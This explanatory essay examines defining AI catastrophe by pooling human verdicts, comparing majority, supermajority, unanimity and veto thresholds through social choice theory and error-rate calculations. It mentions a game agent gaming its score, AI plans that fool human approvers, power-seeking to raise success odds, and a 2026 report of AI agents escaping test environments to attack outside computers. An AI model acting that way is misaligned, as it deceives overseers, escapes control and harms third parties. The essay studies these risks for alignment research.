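# Combining many people's verdicts into a standard for what counts as an AI catastrophe

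## The idea of defining catastrophe by asking people

Defining catastrophe by verdict is a proposal for the minimal goal of a powerful AI system. The designers ask a group of people whether each of many possible outcomes would be a catastrophe, and they build the system to avoid the outcomes the group condemns. People disagree about many outcomes, so the proposal needs a rule for combining their answers into one classification, which could be a simple majority, a supermajority, unanimity, or a veto by any single person. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on goals that people would endorse. It responds to the long-standing difficulty of writing down a complete account of human values in a form that a machine could safely pursue.

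### Why settle for the absence of catastrophe

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes two goals for alignment. Maximalist alignment aims at the correct or best scheme of human values for a whole society or the world. Minimalist alignment ties the system to some plausible scheme of values and concentrates on avoiding unsafe outcomes. The case for minimalism is that designers can rarely state a broad objective exactly, so the system pursues a proxy for it, and optimising even a proxy that is almost right can be disastrous. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles indefinitely and never finished the race. Rights may be harder still to encode, because a right forbids certain acts however much they would add to the score. Gabriel does not think minimalism is enough,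 since a system could be safe and reliable and still be far from what people want.

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, responds to the same difficulty. He proposes that designers first specify "the absence of a catastrophe", perhaps with a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and leave the full account of value for later. An AI that met this goal would give humanity time to work on the harder problem. Dalrymple concedes that the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify too. He thinks the main difficulty is connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI acts, and he hopes that AI systems of roughly human ability can do much of that work.

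Dalrymple wants people to write and audit a formal specification, a precise statement that a plan must provably satisfy, rather than to poll anyone about catastrophes. He would use human reactions to simulated consequences only to find safety properties missing from the specification. His reason, which applies to any scheme based on verdicts, is that an AI searching for plans people will approve will tend to find plans that fool them. The verdict proposal keeps his goal but defines it differently. Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, but it has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now builds tools for verifying software, hardware and control systems,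 mainly for cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser.

A comment by Wei Dai under Dalrymple's list shows how much a specification of catastrophe might have to contain. Dai's example is AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. A test for that outcome would have to distinguish arguments that corrupt people from arguments that improve their views, and Dai suspects that this requires a full account of human values or of sound philosophical reasoning. Dalrymple replied that his system would give only descriptive arguments that a plan meets the specification, and that its penalties would steer the search away from propaganda. That may keep his system from persuading people, but it does not define the catastrophe Dai had in mind.

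### Two written definitions and their hard cases

Philosophers have tried to define the worst catastrophes directly. The most careful survey of the options is *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Greaves starts with the obvious candidate, human extinction, and finds several problems with it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can matter. Replacement by another kind of being, including artificial intelligence, "need not be a catastrophe" from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Greaves therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This is still too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people live badly, and a collapse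 from which civilisation never recovers.

A broader definition has to measure how bad an event is. The one Greaves prefers classes an event as an existential catastrophe if it brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. Write V for the value of the future, E(V) for its expected value before the event, E(V; C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(V; X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Leaving permanence aside, C is a catastrophe when

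E(V) − E(V; C) > α × [E(V) − E(V; X)],

where α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% for α and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. An event that destroyed 70% of the value at stake would then be a catastrophe on one reasonable reading and not on the other.

The larger gap is V itself. On a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is enormously bad because it prevents so many lives. It is less clear what follows from a person-affecting view, which, roughly, judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. Some writers hold that human extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. Greaves assumes for simplicity that extinction is enormously bad, and says that anyone who rejects this assumption will need a different benchmark. Two people could therefore accept her formula and still disagree about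 whether peaceful replacement by machines satisfies it. A purely descriptive definition would remove V from the text, but its drafter must choose the descriptions, and Greaves notes that this choice draws on the drafter's own values and factual beliefs.

Legislators have taken the descriptive route. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes transparency duties on companies that train the largest AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a company's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

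- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded some risks altogether, among them risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

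A text like this is far easier to apply than Greaves's formula, and companies can plan around it. It has trouble with cases near its numerical thresholds and cases outside its categories. It counts an incident that kills fifty-one people but not one that kills fifty. That threshold changed during drafting, from more than 100 people in a California Assembly committee analysis to 50 in a later Assembly analysis. A dictatorship that an AI helped to install through many small, bloodless steps could fall outside the definition, because no single incident would injure enough people. The gradual replacement of humanity by machines could also fall outside it if nobody came to harm. It is unfair to test a reporting law on these cases, since the Legislature never meant it as the goal of an AI system, but a definition meant to serve as such a goal has to cover them.

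In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Apart from a clause on models that deceive their developers, the act requires an incident to be reported only if it led to death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Advocates of stricter rules wanted a lower threshold so that more incidents like these would be reported, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the reporting duty. A panel of experts later recommended wider reporting, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In this case, people judged new incidents serious and then tried to change the text to fit that judgement. The proposal to define catastrophe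 by verdict would use such judgements directly instead of a written definition.

Fixed wording has an advantage over verdicts, because a company can read a number in a statute but cannot know how a panel will answer a question nobody has asked it yet. California's Legislature ordered a yearly review of which models and developers SB 53 covers. It told the reviewers to favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that a company can apply before it starts training, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The list of definitions for review does not include "catastrophic risk".

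### From many verdicts to one standard

Gabriel describes a family of indirect methods that give a machine examples of good conduct instead of stated principles, on the grounds that "we know it when we see it". Defining catastrophe by people's verdicts applies the same idea to bad outcomes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Someone describes an outcome. Following Dalrymple, the description should cover the whole course of events, including what the AI does along the way, because a judge who sees only the final state might clear a prosperous society without learning that the AI had killed its opponents to build it.
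2. Each judge gives a verdict, yes or no, on whether the outcome would be a catastrophe. A judge who answers yes condemns the outcome, and one who answers no clears it. A real person may give the verdict, or a model may predict what that person would say, which matters because an AI considers far more outcomes than any group could read about.
3. A rule combines the verdicts into a single classification.
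4. The AI avoids the outcomes that the rule classes as catastrophes. It can seldom do so with certainty, and Dalrymple warns against asking it to make the probability of success as high as possible, since an AI can always raise that probability a little by gaining more power. He would cap the target at a reasonable level, for instance 98%.

The panel consists of n judges. Under the simplest rules, an outcome x is a catastrophe if the number of judges who condemn it, c(x), is at least a threshold k. On a panel of 100, requiring a simple majority to condemn means k = 51, and requiring a two-thirds supermajority to condemn means k = 67. If a two-thirds supermajority is instead required to clear an outcome, it needs 67 clearing verdicts to count as acceptable, so 34 condemning verdicts are enough to make it a catastrophe, and k = 34.

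"Unanimity" can mean that every judge must agree to clear an outcome or that every judge must agree to condemn it. The single-veto rule (k = 1) requires unanimity to clear, because one condemning verdict makes the outcome a catastrophe. Under unanimity to condemn (k = n), one clearing verdict is enough to clear the outcome. All these rules weight every verdict equally, so a judge with mild misgivings counts as much as one who is horrified.

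The AI may act within the permitted set, which contains every outcome that the rule does not class as a catastrophe. A rule fails when the panel clears an outcome it should have condemned (a missed catastrophe) or condemns one it should have cleared (a false alarm). Both terms assume that there is a right answer. That assumption is safest where judges disagree about facts, such as whether a vaccine will work, and much less safe where they agree on every fact but differ over what matters. Gabriel insists that a record of what people believe cannot settle what ought to be done, because those people could be mistaken. He also argues that, among people with different moral beliefs, the main task is to find fair principles they can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. On that view, a panel could have authority without being infallible, but only if its members and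 its rule were fair.

The default outcome is what happens if the AI does nothing. Dalrymple uses a similar baseline, the course the world would take if no powerful AI system acted, and would penalise plans for departing from it. The two baselines differ when other powerful AI systems are active, because the default outcome includes their actions and Dalrymple's baseline does not. The default outcome may itself be harmful, and judges can condemn it like any other.

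### A running example

The figures below are invented. A panel of 100 judges considers six outcomes, and each judge either condemns or clears each one.

| Outcome | Judges who condemn it | Judges who clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 96 | 4 |
| Permanent world dictatorship | 88 | 12 |
| Peaceful replacement of humanity by AI successors | 62 | 38 |
| Everyone living in a pleasant simulation | 41 | 59 |
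| The end of organised religion | 30 | 70 |
| The AI doing nothing (the default outcome) | 2 | 98 |

Even extinction is not condemned by all 100 judges, which is realistic given the range of views that Greaves reports. The verdicts on AI successors could split over a question of fact (whether the successors would have experiences) or a question of value (whether it matters that humans are gone). The table's short description leaves each judge to assume an answer to the question of fact, so some of the 62 and some of the 38 may have different futures in mind. Many believers would see the end of organised religion as a grave loss, while some of their neighbours would see no loss, and better information might not resolve the disagreement. The two judges who condemn the AI's doing nothing may be thinking of people who will die of diseases that it could have cured.

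## What majority, supermajority, unanimity and a single veto each do with the same verdicts

Changing the threshold changes the standard even when no judge changes a verdict. The table applies five thresholds to the running example of 100 judges and six outcomes.

| Outcome | Judges who condemn it | k = 1 (single veto) | k = 34 (two thirds needed to clear) | k = 51 (simple majority) | k = 67 (two thirds needed to condemn) | k = 100 (unanimity to condemn) |
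|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 96 | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | permitted |
| Permanent world dictatorship | 88 | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | permitted |
| Peaceful replacement of humanity by AI successors | 62 | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | permitted | permitted |
| Everyone living in a pleasant simulation | 41 | catastrophe | catastrophe | permitted | permitted | permitted |
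| The end of organised religion | 30 | catastrophe | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| The AI doing nothing (the default outcome) | 2 | catastrophe | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The single-veto rule makes everything a catastrophe, even the AI's doing nothing, which two judges condemn. If condemnation must be unanimous, nothing is a catastrophe, because four judges clear even human extinction. Neither rule gives an AI a usable goal for this panel, so the practical disagreement is about the three columns in between. Raising k from 34 to 51 permits the pleasant simulation, and raising it to 67 also permits the peaceful replacement of humanity.

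The condemned sets are nested, because an outcome that reaches a high threshold also reaches every lower one (if j < k, then c(x) ≥ k implies c(x) ≥ j). Raising the threshold can therefore take outcomes off the list of catastrophes but never add one, so the rules differ only in how strict they are. The 100 possible thresholds in the example produce only seven different lists. Every threshold from 42 to 62 gives the same list as a simple majority, and k = 3 differs from the single veto only in permitting the AI to do nothing.

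Changing the threshold also doesn't change how the outcomes rank by the number of judges who condemn them. Since 62 judges condemn the AI successors and 41 condemn the simulation, no single threshold can forbid the simulation while permitting the successors. Someone who thinks the simulation is the worse future has to argue about who the judges are, what they know, or whether every outcome should face the same threshold.

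### Supermajorities to condemn and supermajorities to clear

"A two-thirds supermajority" can mean that two-thirds must vote to condemn an outcome (k = 67) or that two-thirds must vote to clear it (k = 34), so the phrase alone doesn't determine which column applies. In the example, the two readings give different results for the AI successors and the simulation. The two readings of "unanimity" give different results for all six outcomes.

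Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, prove a result that connects the two readings. They let a group set one threshold for accepting a statement and another for accepting its negation. Take the statement "this outcome is a catastrophe", and write k for the number of verdicts needed to condemn and m for the number needed to clear. Every outcome is sure to get a classification if and only if k + m ≤ n + 1. No outcome can get both classifications if and only if k + m > n. Since these are whole numbers, the panel reaches exactly one classification every time only when

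k + m = n + 1.

On a panel of 100, the number of votes needed to call an event a catastrophe and the number needed to block that verdict add up to 101. Each rule can therefore be described correctly by either number, and a designer can avoid confusion by always stating k, the number needed to call the event a catastrophe.

*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) explains that a supermajority rule lets a minority block a change, while a submajority rule lets a minority force one. The rule k = 34 is a submajority rule if condemning counts as the change and a supermajority rule if clearing does. Thresholds below one half are unusual, but they exist. One fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a roll-call vote. *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which hears a case if four of its nine justices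 vote to do so. In both cases the minority can force a recorded vote or a hearing but can't decide the matter itself. These precedents are better support for letting 34 judges send an outcome back for further study than for letting them forbid it.

A designer might try to avoid the choice by requiring 67 verdicts for either classification. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, call this a symmetrical special-majority rule, and they call the familiar kind, in which one option wins by default, asymmetrical. The symmetrical rule favours neither side, but it leaves many questions open. In the running example the thresholds add up to 134, well above 101, and the panel reaches no decision on the AI successors or the simulation. Goodin and List suggest ways to settle undecided cases, such as letting judges extrapolate from decided matters or letting each member of a federation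 go its own way. The federal solution does not work for human extinction, which cannot happen in one country and not in another. Extrapolation only postpones the problem if it can also fail to give an answer. Eventually the AI must treat an undecided outcome as forbidden, which turns the rule into k = 34, or as permitted, which turns it into k = 67.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for simple majority rule concerns choices between two options. Kenneth May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states these conditions in a form that applies directly to verdicts.

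- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of verdicts.
- **Anonymity.** Only the number of judges on each side matters. If two judges exchange verdicts, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** The rule treats condemning and clearing alike. If every judge switches to the opposite verdict, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If some judges switch from clearing to condemning and nobody switches the other way, the result cannot move towards clearing. If it was a tie, it becomes a condemnation.

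The proof is short for a panel of 100. Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many judges condemn. Suppose 50 condemn and 50 clear. If every judge switches, neutrality requires the result to reverse, but the count is still 50 to 50, so the result must also stay the same. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. By positive responsiveness, a fifty-first condemning verdict turns the tie into a condemnation, and further condemning verdicts cannot undo it. By neutrality, 51 or more clearing verdicts must clear the outcome, so the rule is majority rule. The threshold k = 51 differs from majority rule only when the judges split evenly, because it then clears the outcome while May's rule declares a tie. An odd number of judges removes the difference.

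Any other threshold fails neutrality. The judges condemn the AI successors by 62 to 38. If every judge changed sides, the count would be 38 to 62, but k = 34 would still make the outcome a catastrophe and k = 67 would still permit it. Every threshold meets the other three conditions, because it gives a result for every combination of verdicts, counts all judges equally, and never moves the result in the opposite direction to a change in verdicts. Rules outside this family violate other conditions. Giving some judges extra votes violates anonymity, and the symmetrical two-thirds rule violates positive responsiveness, because a sixty-third condemning verdict would still leave the AI successors undecided.

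A rule loses more neutrality the further its threshold is from a simple majority. Hermida-Rivera replaces neutrality with a weaker condition, under which reversing every vote must reverse the result exactly when at least q voters support one side. He proves that, for each q above half the voters, the only anonymous and responsive rules that satisfy this condition are those in which one particular option wins if and only if it gets at least q votes. Under his condition, the loss for the panel of 100 can be measured by counting how many of the 101 possible numbers of condemning judges, from 0 to 100, give the same result after every vote is reversed. There is one such number under k = 51, 33 under either two-thirds rule, and 99 under the single veto or unanimity to condemn. The two-thirds rules, k = 34 and k = 67, therefore depart from majority rule by the same amount in opposite directions.

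Dietrich and List drop neutrality. They keep universal domain and anonymity and add three undemanding conditions: the classification of an outcome depends only on the verdicts about that outcome, each classification is possible under some combination of verdicts, and extra support for a classification never overturns it. The rules that meet all five conditions are exactly the threshold rules. The threshold can be any number from 1 to n and can differ between outcomes. Only neutrality fixed it at one half, so a designer who drops neutrality needs some other reason for choosing a number.

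Goodin and List present the choice as a trilemma in which no rule can simultaneously give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and avoid declaring a tie when one side has more votes. Simple majority gives up the minority veto. An asymmetrical special majority gives up equal treatment, and a symmetrical one allows ties even when one side has more votes. Since the AI must ultimately treat each outcome as forbidden or permitted, its designers have to choose between protecting minorities and treating the two verdicts alike.

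### The case for treating the two verdicts unequally

May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule when the options have equal standing, as two candidates for an office do, but condemning and clearing an outcome do not. Condemning an outcome rules it out for the AI, while clearing it leaves the AI free to pursue it or not, and wrongly clearing an outcome may do far more harm than wrongly condemning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a group may reasonably give up neutrality between answers when there is a presumption in favour of one, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

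Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues more generally that a violation of neutrality means only that the rule favours one side and that somebody must justify the favour. The essay's main example is a three-fifths requirement for new public spending, which it justifies by arguing that special interests push spending up. It also says that someone prone to overeating may sensibly make it harder to decide to eat than to decide not to. Both justifications depend on a known tendency to err in one direction. A designer who wants a low threshold for condemning could point to a similar tendency, for instance that people building or selling a powerful AI will press for permission more than others will press for restraint.

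Goodin and List state the opposing complaint that favouring a default is arbitrary unless someone can justify the choice of default. They quote the philosopher Brian Barry, who imagined a critic replying that the status quo could not get the required majority either. In the running example, this reply fails against k = 34 because 98 judges clear the default outcome of doing nothing, more than enough to pass the two-thirds test applied to the AI's other options. The reply succeeds against the single veto because the default cannot get unanimous clearance either. A designer can therefore check whether the complaint applies by putting the default to the same test as every other option.

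Hermida-Rivera offers a different reason for keeping the status quo after a close vote. If neither side has many firm supporters, he suggests, legislators are not very sure which option is better and should probably avoid a risky and costly reform. For an AI, this means avoiding any outcome that a large majority has not cleared, which again gives a threshold like k = 34. The argument works if the judges are hesitant, but it is much weaker if the 62 who condemn the AI successors and the 38 who clear them are all certain, because the split then reflects confident disagreement.

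None of this settles whether clearing an outcome or condemning it should require more votes, and two familiar analogies seem to support opposite answers. Goodin and List note that people often defend supermajorities as the closest practical substitute for unanimity. Libertarians, for example, hold that a government should ideally tax people only with everyone's consent, but they accept a large majority because universal consent is unattainable. On that analogy, the AI should ideally act only where every judge clears the outcome, and k = 34 is a workable substitute for k = 1. A criminal jury should ideally convict only unanimously, but English juries may convict by ten to two. If a possible future is like a defendant, the AI should ideally avoid only what every judge condemns, and k = 67 is a workable substitute for k = 100.

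The jury analogy is the weaker of the two. Unlike a defendant, who has a claim not to be punished undeservedly, a possible future has no claim to come about, though people who would benefit from it may have one. The tax and jury safeguards also both exist to restrain the state, which is the powerful party in those cases. Here the AI is the powerful party, so the corresponding safeguard makes it harder to approve the AI's actions.

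### Yudkowsky's asymmetry and his reservation

A similar asymmetry appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), one of the earliest proposals for basing an AI's goals on many people's wishes. In it, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that those wishes agree. He calls strong agreement among these wishes "coherence". Coherence grows as more people agree and shrinks as more people object. It also depends on how strongly people feel, which yes-or-no verdicts leave out. Yudkowsky writes that it "should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence".

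He then distinguishes preventing something from making something specific happen. Ruling out a narrow slice of the possible futures takes less consensus than steering humanity into one. As the slice gets narrower, ruling it out takes even less consensus and steering into it takes even more. He therefore wants the first version of the AI to be slow to accept a "yes" and to listen carefully for a "no". In his deliberately silly example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

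This supports a lower threshold k for condemning an outcome than a majority, because condemning an outcome prevents it, while clearing it lets the AI steer toward it. It does not support one fixed k, because some descriptions cover many more futures than others. "Permanent world dictatorship" describes a fairly narrow range of futures, while "the end of organised religion" covers a vast number that may have little else in common. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, the panel should need more condemning verdicts to forbid all of those futures than to forbid a dictatorship. Dietrich and List's theorem allows thresholds to vary in this way, but then the panel could condemn one outcome and clear another that received more condemning verdicts. Judges could also disagree about how broad each description is.

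The distinction between preventing and steering weakens as prohibitions accumulate. One condemnation rules out some futures and leaves the rest open. Thousands of condemnations, each easy to justify because it rules out so little, could leave only a narrow range of permitted futures. The AI would then be steering humanity into that range without the high consensus Yudkowsky asks for. This happens fastest under the single-veto rule. A designer who relies on his asymmetry should therefore check how wide a range of futures remains permitted, as well as each prohibition.

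Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky withdrew part of his support for these rules. He had come to see the first AI as a means of asking humanity what arrangement it wants, rather than as the final arrangement. He wrote that a sufficiently strong win might therefore have to be able to rewrite the initial system entirely. If every large change needed broad agreement, the programmers' first attempt would become too hard to change. He particularly worried about compromise, because people who must compromise on how to abolish compromise will almost never abolish it. He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence to "auxiliary dynamics", features that might suit a pleasant world. The initial system could include them only if they did not clog it or demand an unrealistic unanimity before anyone could adopt better rules. He left the original passage in the paper and said he was still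 working this out.

The paper also gives a historical reason to be wary of making outcomes easy to forbid. Yudkowsky imagines how Americans of 1800 would see the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. He expects that something about the distant future would similarly horrify people today, however well things go. A panel from 1800 with a low threshold for forbidding changes would have blocked some that most people now regard as progress, and a simple majority of that panel would probably have blocked some of them too. Yudkowsky nevertheless considers having one broad-minded person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and either approve or reject it. Every threshold is the same on a panel of one. He doesn't decide whether such a check would be necessary, and he thinks it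 would be hard to set up safely.

His reservation is about changing the rules, so it has less force against a standard that only classifies outcomes. A designer could accept it by using k = 34 for outcomes and a simple majority for proposals to change the threshold or the panel. The designer would also need to exempt changes to the threshold from being judged as outcomes. Otherwise, 34 judges could condemn such a change under the old rule and keep that rule in force.

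## Which threshold makes the fewest costly mistakes when judges can be wrong

A designer who gives up May's neutrality condition needs another reason for choosing a threshold, and one possible reason is to limit the harm from judges' mistakes. Suppose every outcome either is or is not a catastrophe, and judges disagree only because some of them are wrong. This assumption fits disputes about facts better than disputes about values, which may have no right answer. Where it holds, the best threshold minimizes the expected harm from missed catastrophes and false alarms, and a designer can calculate it if they know how often the judges err.

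### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first theorem of this kind in 1785. The modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) has two assumptions.

- **Independence.** Whether one judge is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.
- **Competence.** Every judge has the same probability of being right, and that probability is greater than one half.

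Under these assumptions, a simple majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows (counting only odd-sized panels, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 100%. In a large panel, the share of judges who are right is likely to be close to each judge's probability of being right, which is above one half, so the majority is likely to be right. With just eleven independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98.8% of the time.

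Condorcet's theorem shows that a majority does better than one judge, but not that a majority is the best threshold. It describes each judge by a single accuracy figure, which doesn't distinguish missed catastrophes from false alarms. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) criticise it for this in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*. An animal can flee when there is no predator or stay when there is one, and these mistakes usually differ in both frequency and cost. The theorem implicitly assumes that the two mistakes are equally likely.

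### Calculating the best threshold

The calculation uses five numbers:

- the hit rate p, the probability that a judge condemns an outcome that really is a catastrophe;
- the false-alarm rate q, the probability that a judge condemns an outcome that is not one;
- the prior probability π that an outcome is a catastrophe, before anyone judges it;
- the cost M of a missed catastrophe;
- the cost F of a false alarm.

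In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the best rule for committees in general. The simpler version here assumes that all n judges have the same p and q and err independently given the true answer.

Suppose that k judges condemn an outcome and n − k clear it. If it is a catastrophe, the probability of that exact pattern of verdicts is p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). If it is harmless, the probability is q^k × (1−q)^(n−k). Dividing the first by the second shows how strongly the verdicts point to a catastrophe. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying this ratio by the prior odds π/(1−π) gives the new odds that the outcome is a catastrophe. Condemning is the cheaper choice when those odds exceed F/M, which means that the panel should condemn when

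(p/q)^k × ((1−p)/(1−q))^(n−k) > (1−π)F / (πM).

If p is greater than q, the left side rises with k, so the best threshold is the smallest k that satisfies the inequality. The judges' abilities affect only the left side, and the stakes affect only the right.

### Eleven balanced judges

Suppose a panel of eleven has p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, one outcome in a hundred is a catastrophe, and missing a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The right side of the inequality is 0.99/(0.01 × 1,000), or 0.099. On the left side, each condemning verdict multiplies the odds by 4 and each clearing verdict divides them by 4. Four condemning verdicts against seven clearing ones give 4^(−3), or about 0.016, which is too low. Five against six give 4^(−1), or 0.25, which is high enough. The best threshold is therefore 5 of 11, only one vote below a simple majority.

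With this threshold, the panel misses 0.2% of catastrophes and condemns 5% of harmless outcomes. If one judge's vote were enough to condemn an outcome, the panel would miss almost no catastrophes, but it would condemn 91% of harmless outcomes, and its expected loss would be thirteen times as high. When ten of these judges clear an outcome and one condemns it, the probability of a catastrophe is about 1 in 26 million. Condemning the outcome on that evidence makes sense only if missing a catastrophe is more than about 26 million times as bad as a false alarm.

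| Cost of a missed catastrophe relative to a false alarm (M/F) | Best threshold out of 11 |
|---|---|
| 25 to 396 | 6 (simple majority) |
| 396 to 6,336 | 5 |
| 6,336 to about 101,000 | 4 |
| about 101,000 to 1.6 million | 3 |
| 1.6 million to 26 million | 2 |
| 26 million to 415 million | 1 (single veto) |
| over 415 million | none: condemn everything |

The last row is a problem for anyone who defends the veto by saying that extinction is immeasurably bad. If M is that large, the panel should condemn even an outcome that all eleven judges clear, so there is no point in asking them. The veto is best only when the stakes fall within a particular range.

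The prior probability matters as much as the costs. If only one outcome in a thousand is a catastrophe, the right side rises to 0.999, and a simple majority becomes the best rule even though M/F is still 1,000. Panel size also matters. For balanced judges, these stakes put the threshold less than one vote below half the panel, whatever the number of judges. On a panel of 100, the best threshold is 50, compared with 51 for a simple majority.

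### Judges who rarely see the danger, and judges who see it everywhere

The result changes when judges often overlook a danger but almost never imagine one. Let p = 0.3 and q = 0.001, and keep the same prior and costs. One condemning verdict now multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 300, while a clearing verdict reduces them by only about 30%, so more than sixteen clearing verdicts are needed to cancel one condemnation. A single veto is now the best rule for a panel of eleven judges. With one judge condemning and ten clearing, the left side of the inequality is about 8.6, far above the required 0.099. With no judge condemning, it is about 0.02, so the panel should clear the outcome.

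The same rule would still be best if a missed catastrophe were only twelve times as bad as a false alarm. Whether a veto is justified depends as much on the kind of error the judges make as on the stakes.

Some catastrophes probably produce judges like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people find it hard to recognise very specific truths. Its example is a panel asked whether the global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. The members may well say no even if the answer is yes. A plan that is fatal because of one obscure flaw presents a similar problem. Most judges will miss the flaw, and a judge who points to it probably has a reason.

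Judges may also condemn too readily. Suppose someone tells them to condemn an outcome whenever they have any doubt, and they then catch 99% of catastrophes but also condemn 60% of harmless outcomes. The best threshold is then 10 of 11. The table compares the three invented panels, using the same prior and costs for each.

| Judges | Hit rate (p) | False-alarm rate (q) | Best threshold | Catastrophes missed | Harmless outcomes condemned |
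|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 5 of 11 | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| Reluctant to condemn | 30% | 0.1% | 1 of 11 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Quick to condemn | 99% | 60% | 10 of 11 | 0.5% | 3.0% |

According to Marshall and colleagues, a large panel reduces both kinds of error only if its threshold, as a share of the panel, lies between the false-alarm rate q and the hit rate p. As the panel grows, the share of judges who condemn settles near p for catastrophes and near q for harmless outcomes, so any threshold between p and q separates the two kinds of outcome. A simple majority is too high a threshold for the reluctant judges, because only 30% of them condemn a real catastrophe. On a very large panel of such judges, majority rule would miss every catastrophe but still be right 99% of the time, because 99% of outcomes are harmless.

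The single veto has the opposite weakness, because it condemns more harmless outcomes as the panel grows. It requires only 1/n of a panel of n judges to object, and that share eventually falls below any false-alarm rate as n increases. If each judge had a veto, even a panel of 100 reluctant judges would condemn 9.5% of harmless outcomes, and a panel of 1,000 would condemn 63%. The best threshold for 100 reluctant judges is 6 votes.

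Marshall and colleagues also let each judge choose how much evidence to require, based on how likely a catastrophe is beforehand and how harmful each kind of error is. If catastrophes are rare or false alarms do more harm, judges become reluctant to call an event a catastrophe, and the panel typically needs a threshold below one half of the votes. If missed catastrophes are the bigger worry, judges say yes more readily, and the panel needs a threshold above one half. This is the reverse of the usual intuition that high stakes call for a low threshold. A designer who urges judges to say yes when in doubt, and also lets any one of them decide the verdict by voting yes, is correcting twice for the risk of missing a catastrophe.

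Requiring two thirds of judges to clear an outcome (k = 34 on a panel of 100) is the best rule only if the judges have certain error rates. With the prior and the weights on each kind of mistake unchanged, it is best for judges who catch 60% of catastrophes and condemn 14% of harmless outcomes. Such a panel is believable, but a designer would need evidence that the real judges resemble it.

### Measuring how often judges err

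Researchers have measured these rates in mammography. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, analysed 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists, knowing whether each patient had cancer. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the patients who had cancer and 33.6% of those who did not.

The researchers drew random groups of radiologists, used half of the mammograms to choose a threshold, and tested it on the other half. Groups of five could raise the hit rate to 86.1% with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist. With a different threshold, they could cut the false-alarm rate to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as a single radiologist. Most of the benefit came from the first nine radiologists.

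These thresholds worked because the researchers could check verdicts against the truth, but nobody has a collection of AI-made futures with known answers. A designer could test judges on past disasters or short-term forecasts, but accuracy on those questions might not carry over to a future unlike anything in history. Small differences in error rates can greatly change the results. If the eleven reluctant judges each raised one false alarm in fifty instead of one in a thousand, together they would veto about 20% of harmless outcomes instead of 1.1%. On a panel of 100 such judges, the same change would raise the best threshold from 6 to 11. It would be hard to tell the two kinds of judge apart without a very long test.

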